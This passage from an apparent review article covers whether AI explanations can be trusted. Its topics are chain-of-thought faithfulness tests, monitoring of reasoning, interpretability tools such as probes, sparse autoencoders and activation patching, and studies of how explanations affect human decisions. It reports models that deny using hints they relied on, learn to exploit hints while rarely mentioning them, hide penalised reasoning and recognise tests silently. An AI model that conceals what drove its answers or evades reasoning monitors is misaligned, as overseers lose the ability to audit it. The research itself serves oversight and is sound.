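The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ all omit the cue. For the professor cue, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra responses made little difference for any model when the cue was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

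The value can be high for 16 responses and very low for one. If every response mentioned the professor with probability 0.13, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. The model can evidently produce a fuller account, but a person who reads a single response would see no mention of the professor 87% of the time. An engineer can sample many responses and look for influences that appear in only a few, which an applicant who gets one letter can't do.

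Some accounts are plainly false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, even though their answers depended on a hint. Such a denial is a false statement rather than an omission, however many more samples are drawn.

### Changing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If the answer stayed the same, they considered the reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model did not need it to reach the answer. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

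In one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, answers depended most on the written reasoning at 13 billion parameters, and less in larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this pattern holds for other families and whether it is informative about faithfulness. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so damaging that reasoning will change fewer of its answers. If a model can multiply 12 by 12 in a single pass, deleting its working will not change the answer, but the working may still be a correct account of how to get 144. If deleting the working does change the answer, the model needed the text, but something the text leaves out may also have influenced the answer.

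Zaman and Srivastava applied two tests of this type to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. First they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Then they trained the model further to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. The two tests also gave different results for gemma-3-4b-it, whose answers were more sensitive to deleting the text and less sensitive to unlearning the steps.

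They also estimated how much of a cue's effect passes through the written reasoning rather than directly from the prompt to the answer. Some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the cue. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to answer B. The chain of thought is then a real cause of the answer, but it doesn't show why the arguments favour B. An engineer can still use it to find a faulty step, but it may mislead an auditor looking for improper influences.

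### Predicting answers to related questions

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different input, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. If the explanation given for the bank model's refusal is short employment, a reader should expect a different result for the same applicant with ten years in her job. The bank can check this prediction by running the changed application.

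In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), self-explanations helped both people and language models acting as judges predict a model's answers to altered questions. Without an explanation, they tended to assume the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, most of all when the original answer had been wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

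The choice of test questions can also hide a serious omission in the explanations. Suppose the bank's explanations mention income and employment, but the applicant's name also affects the model's decisions. If 95 of 100 altered applications change only income or employment and five change only the name, a reader who trusts the explanations could predict 95 results correctly and still miss every effect of the name. A test meant to detect discrimination needs many cases in which only the sensitive detail changes.

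The bank could also ask the model itself what change to the application would have led to approval, and then submit the changed application. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that this check needs a new conversation, because an earlier decision left in the context may bias the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed changes that altered their decisions. One style of prompt, which guided the model with rationales, made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. The proposed changes were smaller and agreed better with the evidence people would choose, but they altered the decision less often.

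Most such tests use planted cues or standard questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. An automated investigator edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and sampled new responses to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function named randomNum, which takes two inputs, max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than max, then adds min, so inputs of 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the names had evidently misled the model.

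Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, even on prompts from a different source and on hint tests, which had not been part of the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results, which limits the method's practical value. Anyone who already has an edit in mind can test it, but an open-ended explanation could name a cause that nobody had thought of.

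Progress on hint tests may not mean similar progress on ordinary questions. The same paper cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on a hint test but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### When the model needs to write things down

METR's main objection to the pessimistic reading of hint tests is that the cues are too easy. A model can process "the professor favours B" in a single pass, without writing anything about it. If a task is too hard to do in one pass, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory, so the text should reveal at least some of the work.

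To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a riddle inside an email. METR first gave each model each clue by itself and asked it to solve the clue immediately, without written reasoning. It called a clue trivial if the model answered correctly at least 99% of the time, and said that a clue required reasoning if the model answered correctly at most 1% of the time. All three clues copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model. METR then attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so lucky guesses were very unlikely.

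METR used a strict standard, which required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which required only that it show every major step. In METR's illustration, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails the strict standard because the model credits a dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because the reader can follow the whole calculation.

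Models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. But among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. A second model, given the problem and the response but not the clue, judged whether the first had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and gave false alarms in 3.8% of the others. Even for clues that needed no written reasoning, it detected about 99% of the cases where one was used.

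This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can be very informative without being complete, but the experiment favoured the detector. METR had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. The runs without clues also used easier problems, so the detector may have learned something from their difficulty. False alarms would matter more in practice. If only one response in 100 relied on something improper, 10,000 responses would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

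According to METR, researchers at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions with other models. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) believe their team's work at the company helped move the field away from the view that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

OpenAI now directly measures how informative a model's reasoning is in this sense, using tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and must work out, for example, whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the first model cheated on a coding task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, finds that monitors that read the reasoning still do substantially better than those that see only actions and final answers. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative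 than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's for most lengths of reasoning.

### What makes omissions likelier

The evidence is clearest for easy tasks. The models METR tested often failed to acknowledge trivial clues, and most of GPT-6 Astra's decline came from chains of thought that were shorter or nearly empty. As models become more capable, they can do more without writing it down, so a test on an older model may overstate how much a newer one will reveal. METR expects written reasoning to be unreliable for simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV. Reacting to an applicant's name is similarly simple, so for the bank, reasoning that never mentions the name is very weak evidence that the name had no influence.

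Studies conflict on whether models tend to omit cues that would look bad in writing. METR reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a cue based on an expert's opinion in 60% of cases and a cue that exposed the grading code in none. When Claude was the judge in Young's study, the models acknowledged the grader more often than the professor, and the stolen answer key most often. METR found that such differences were sensitive to small changes in how it presented the cue, so neither ranking reliably predicts which influences a new model will omit.

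A cue that fits easily into an ordinary argument may be a greater risk. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions, but the model's reasoning, even when long, gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so for this cue a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss something the user was told. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a helpful hint leads to an argument that works without it, so the model has less reason to mention the hint.

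Training can also make a model's stated reasoning diverge from its behaviour. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it can learn to omit that reasoning and keep the behaviour, although *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on how often this happens as inconsistent. Rewarding only correct answers avoids that pressure, but the model may still not disclose what influenced its answer. In experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues that Young summarises, models trained this way learned to exploit hints for higher scores but mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

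## When do explanations drawn from a model's internals mislead?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, but the influence must still have passed through the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer. An engineer with full access to the bank's language model can record every activation, but she still has to work out what thousands of unlabelled numbers mean. The methods for doing this can fail in some of the same ways as explanations made from outside the model.

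### Three ways to read activations

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's loan decisions depend on an applicant's sex, which the form does not record but a first name usually reveals. They could train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell men's applications from women's. If the probe correctly identifies the applicant's sex in new applications, the activations contain information about sex.

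For a probe, she has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not require this. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a learned feature, $z_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$, which favours accurate reconstructions that use few features at once. The method assumes that networks store concepts as directions and that only a few concepts are active at any time. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it. If a feature labelled "childcare" were active on many refused applications, the engineer could investigate why.

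Activation patching tests cause and effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores the activations of one component during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the new ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. A finer version replaces only the part of the activations that lies along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1:

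$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\,v$$

Here $h_A$ are the activations from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_B$ are those from the Colosseum run.

### Labels that hold on only one dataset

The texts that someone uses to label a feature can determine the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT sentences from four collections and read the ten that activated each chosen neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have labelled it a neuron for song titles.

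Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from BERT experiments without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those furthest along a random direction, and 14% of those drawn at random. Since random directions did as well as neurons, a clear pattern is not evidence that the network uses that neuron for that concept. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble each other. Each neuron also had 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections of sentences, because each collection occupies its own region of the activation space and has a different kind of sentence at the extreme.

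Some directions kept part of their meaning across collections. Within each collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs. In 5.9% of pairs, it moved the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about twice the share expected if the two collections were unrelated. A label can therefore be right in general, but the bank's engineer should check any label written from web pages against real loan applications.

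### Information the model does not use

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether presence implies use in models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using the models' activations.

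For the simplest model, which adds up a vector for each word, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same model was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe was right 82.4% of the time. The past-tense data were not entirely past tense, because a program had assigned the tenses and it agreed with the original labels in only 89% of cases. But a few stray sentences are unlikely to explain the nearly identical accuracies. Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on other text. When a simple model trained on the full dataset started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

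A probe that identifies the sex of 95% of loan applicants from a model's internals would show only that the text contains enough clues to infer it. An engineer would still have to change the name on the form to find out whether sex affects the model's decisions.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A probe can be a good detector even if it explains nothing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included tricks for getting round a model's safeguards that were absent from the training data. On this test set, an ordinary linear probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time.

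Probes that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar examples, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team had expected sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

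The autoencoders lost some of the relevant information, since a linear probe did slightly worse on their reconstructions than on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not represent it with a small set of features.

The features helped the team find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. Removing such cues probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate what the autoencoders contributed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used autoencoders to find accidental patterns in datasets, but got similar results from simpler methods. Their post *Takeaways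 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared when they looked harder for a strong alternative. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Random baselines

Early support for sparse autoencoders came from how well people and language models could label their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features scored higher than the alternatives it tested, especially in early layers. In the usual test, one language model labels a feature based on the texts that activate it most, and another uses the label to predict which new texts will activate it.

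*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to language models whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for the trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may simply pass on structure already in the text. A feature that responds to one word is easy to label correctly, but the label doesn't show what the network has learned. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in the random ones, and the score did not reflect this difference.

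In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for labelling, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify a concept such as a text's language. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, such as changing which country Paris is in but not what language people speak there.

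These close matches came mostly from a baseline whose directions had to stay near their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. That restriction still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise its cosine with some true concept from about 0 to 0.6. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the baseline could have learned a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder captured 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and its editing score fell to about 0.6. The scores do respond to learning, but an autoencoder can still score well when its directions must stay near random starting points.

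Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from known directions. They mixed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real models behave similarly, an autoencoder is most likely to miss a model's reaction to something rare, such as an unusual phrase that triggers harmful behaviour, so an evaluator learns little from finding no suspicious feature.

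### Patching through an inactive pathway

Patching can also mislead, although it seems safer than labelling because it changes the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch along a chosen direction can change the output in the expected way even if the model never uses that direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It calculates three internal numbers, $h=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. It would change if $h_2$ did, but $h_2$ is always zero, so the output comes entirely from $h_3$.

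Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The original activations are $(1,0,1)$ and the source activations are $(5,0,5)$. Along this direction they differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\times2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ does so in any normal run. The patch uses a real difference in $h_1$ to set $h_2$ to a value that no input produces. SHAP has the same problem with input features when it tests a model on a 22-year-old with 30 years in her job.

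Makelov and colleagues then found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that it does this partly by passing on the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. They applied it to a block of neurons in one layer that the earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name, in the model's scores, that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

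| What the patch replaced | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next step in the pathway uses | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the block of neurons, replacing the activity along the learned direction has a large effect, although replacing all of the block's activity has almost none. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of that effect, as it did in the small network. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part makes little difference, so the direction learned there is much better evidence of how the model works.

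*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of the result for the block of neurons. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of the block might instead both carry the signal and normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in many layers. Under either interpretation, the patch alone does not show how the model normally finds the name.

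Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the change in output is roughly $w^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets of activations and $w$ is the gradient of the output. If $\Delta$ is split into a learned part and a remainder at right angles to it, then

$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top\Delta_{\text{learned}} + w^\top\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

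Training that rewards a larger effect on the output selects directions whose effect the rest of the activations would normally reduce. If the whole state moves the output by 1 and the learned direction moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. On one widely used benchmark, the median effect of learned directions was two to three times that of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising their own, most of the excess disappeared.

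The 140.7% in the table is therefore not evidence that the learned direction isolates the name's position better than the full residual stream does. An evaluator can catch many such errors by also replacing the whole state and comparing the two effects. This comparison can also mislead, because when a patch disables an important component, a normally inactive backup can take over and make the disabled component look unimportant.

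### What internals have revealed before release

Despite these failures, developers now examine internals before releasing a model. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covered probes for whether the model represented a situation as a test. In 2026, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders and other tools in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its report on Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations on training transcripts.

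Some of the strongest results come from a newer method that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

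An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such conversation, the explanations drawn from the model's internals repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. This is strong evidence that the method can reveal an unsuspected cause, because the faulty data existed whether or not the explanations were accurate.

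The method also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, these signs appeared in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's text never mentioned a test. The rate on ordinary conversations was 4%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly check what the model represented, but the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as they should if the measurement is valid.

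The texts can also contain false statements. For example, they might name a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty never mentions. Training rewards a text only for helping to reconstruct the activations, so its statements need not all be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise relying on themes that recur over several tokens rather than on details. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they also edited the text to mention a mouse and used the resulting difference in activations to steer the model. This changed the rhyme only about half the time.

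### Building the explanation into the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) argues that most of these failures have one cause. Standard training rewards a model only for good predictions. Many internal arrangements predict equally well, and nothing in training favours those whose parts match human concepts. Researchers use probes and autoencoders to look for such parts after training, but the parts may not exist, or the model's predictions may not depend on them. The paper adds that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features, which casts doubt on the idea that each one finds the model's own concepts.

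This argument concerns guarantees, so the positive results do not refute it. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream and the activations behind the Russian replies show that ordinary training sometimes produces readable variables that affect the output, but researchers needed further tests to establish this. The argument is strongest against probes and against untested labels. It is weaker against patching when the patched activations resemble ones the model normally produces, because patching measures an effect on the output instead of assuming one. Madsen and colleagues cite the random baselines as evidence against autoencoders, but Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

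Their alternative is to train the model so that its explanations have to be correct. They work at Guide Labs, whose model Steerling-8B has a layer of labelled concepts between the main network and the output. The score for each possible next token $y$ is a sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not explain. Suppose a model of this kind gives the word "refuse" a score of 3.0, with 2.1 from "unstable income", 0.4 from "short employment" and 0.5 unexplained. Removing "unstable income" at that layer will lower the score to exactly 0.9. The model also learns from text with some tokens masked, so deleting a word to measure its importance no longer creates an off-distribution input.

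To prepare, Guide Labs built a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B's concept layer takes up 4% of its parameters. On average, the model scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. The team got a better estimate by training smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, while the models' concepts became easier to interpret.

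The explanation is exact only from the concept layer onwards, because the main network, which determines which concepts are active, remains a black box. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label incomplete even though the arithmetic was right. Even if the bank adopted a model like Steerling-8B, the concept "unstable income" could be active partly because of the applicant's first name. An evaluator also can't add such a layer to a finished model without further training, so the method, like Rudin's advice, does not help an outside auditor.

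## When do explanations make people's decisions worse?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still lead its reader to a worse decision. Researchers can't detect this by examining the model, so they give people similar problems with and without explanations and compare their answers. The results often seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different outcomes.

### Confidence, agreement, accuracy and caught errors

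Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a model's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A study might measure how confident she feels, how often she agrees with the model, how many of her final decisions are right, or how many of the model's errors she catches. In this invented example, explanations improve every outcome except the last:

| Outcome | Recommendation only | With explanation |
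|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Agreement with the model | 78 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 78 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Model errors caught | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

With explanations, she accepts eight more right recommendations and six more wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and a bank would not notice the increase if it only asked its staff how confident they felt. Her accuracy improves slightly, but she still does no better than the model would alone.

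Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the model. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the share of right ones that she accepts, and $r$ the share of wrong ones that she corrects. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

In the example, explanations raise $a$ from 0.85 to 0.95 and lower $r$ from 0.5 to 0.2. This improves her accuracy only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. With a model that is right 60% of the time, her accuracy would fall from 71% to 65%. The same explanations could therefore help at release and do harm later if the model's accuracy fell below 75%.

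### Few papers test explanations on people

Most papers on explanation methods report none of these outcomes. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Of these, 128 included tests of their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives 126 instead of 128.

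The true share of papers that tested explanations with users is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study" and a paper that described its experiment only in those words counted as untested. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. They reply that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the share only to 7%. By either count, most papers provide no direct evidence about how people use the explanations.

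Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many tests only asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Favourable answers to these questions do not show that anyone made a better decision.

### The same kind of explanation on two tasks

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the outcomes separately in three experiments with science and engineering students, whom they paid for each right answer. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model.

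The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence at the same three stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 on a five-point scale. The explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate.

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each tried ten puzzles. One group had no help, and the others saw an AI's answers, which were right for six puzzles and wrong for four. The students who also saw a written explanation corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), while those who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%).

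The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Across all four groups with AI help, differences in the correction rate fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The written explanations and the probabilities came from different models, so the two groups saw different errors, and one model's errors may have been easier to notice. Correcting an error also required finding the right answer among eight options. Students without help did this only 24.6% of the time, so many of those who failed to correct an error may simply have found the puzzle too hard.

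The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, of which 60% were again right. The table compares the results with the two groups from the puzzle experiment:

| Task and help | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
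| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On these questions, the students with the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were the only group to do better than the model alone, and their accuracy was higher than every other group's by a statistically significant margin. But they left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

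Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The LSAT explanations covered every answer option, while the puzzle explanations justified only the chosen one. ChatGPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of its mistakes on that task. The researchers therefore conclude that no single kind of help is best for every task. The paper's first version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, made the stronger claim that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance, according to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

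### Doctors and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw an ordinary model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

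Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Although the explanations did not hide the bias, most of the damage to clinicians' decisions remained. Similarly, unwarned participants in the dog-breed study seldom rejected a model with a planted shortcut.

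Clinicians in the experiment who saw the explanations did 2.3 points better with the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could be a small harm or a recovery of more than half the loss, so the experiment does not show that the explanations made decisions worse. Although the result is only weak evidence that such explanations have no effect, it is strong evidence against relying on them to protect patients from a biased model.

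Later experiments have found that the effect depends on the reader. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) summarises the final results, published in *Nature Medicine* that August. Every kind of explanation made members of the public more accurate at judging whether moles were cancerous, but largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

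Specialists sometimes gain from explanations, but usually not by much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added, but the gain from the heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% using AI without explanations and 82.7% with them, a significant gain. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse, although some of these individual changes were probably due to chance.

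### Does step-by-step reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

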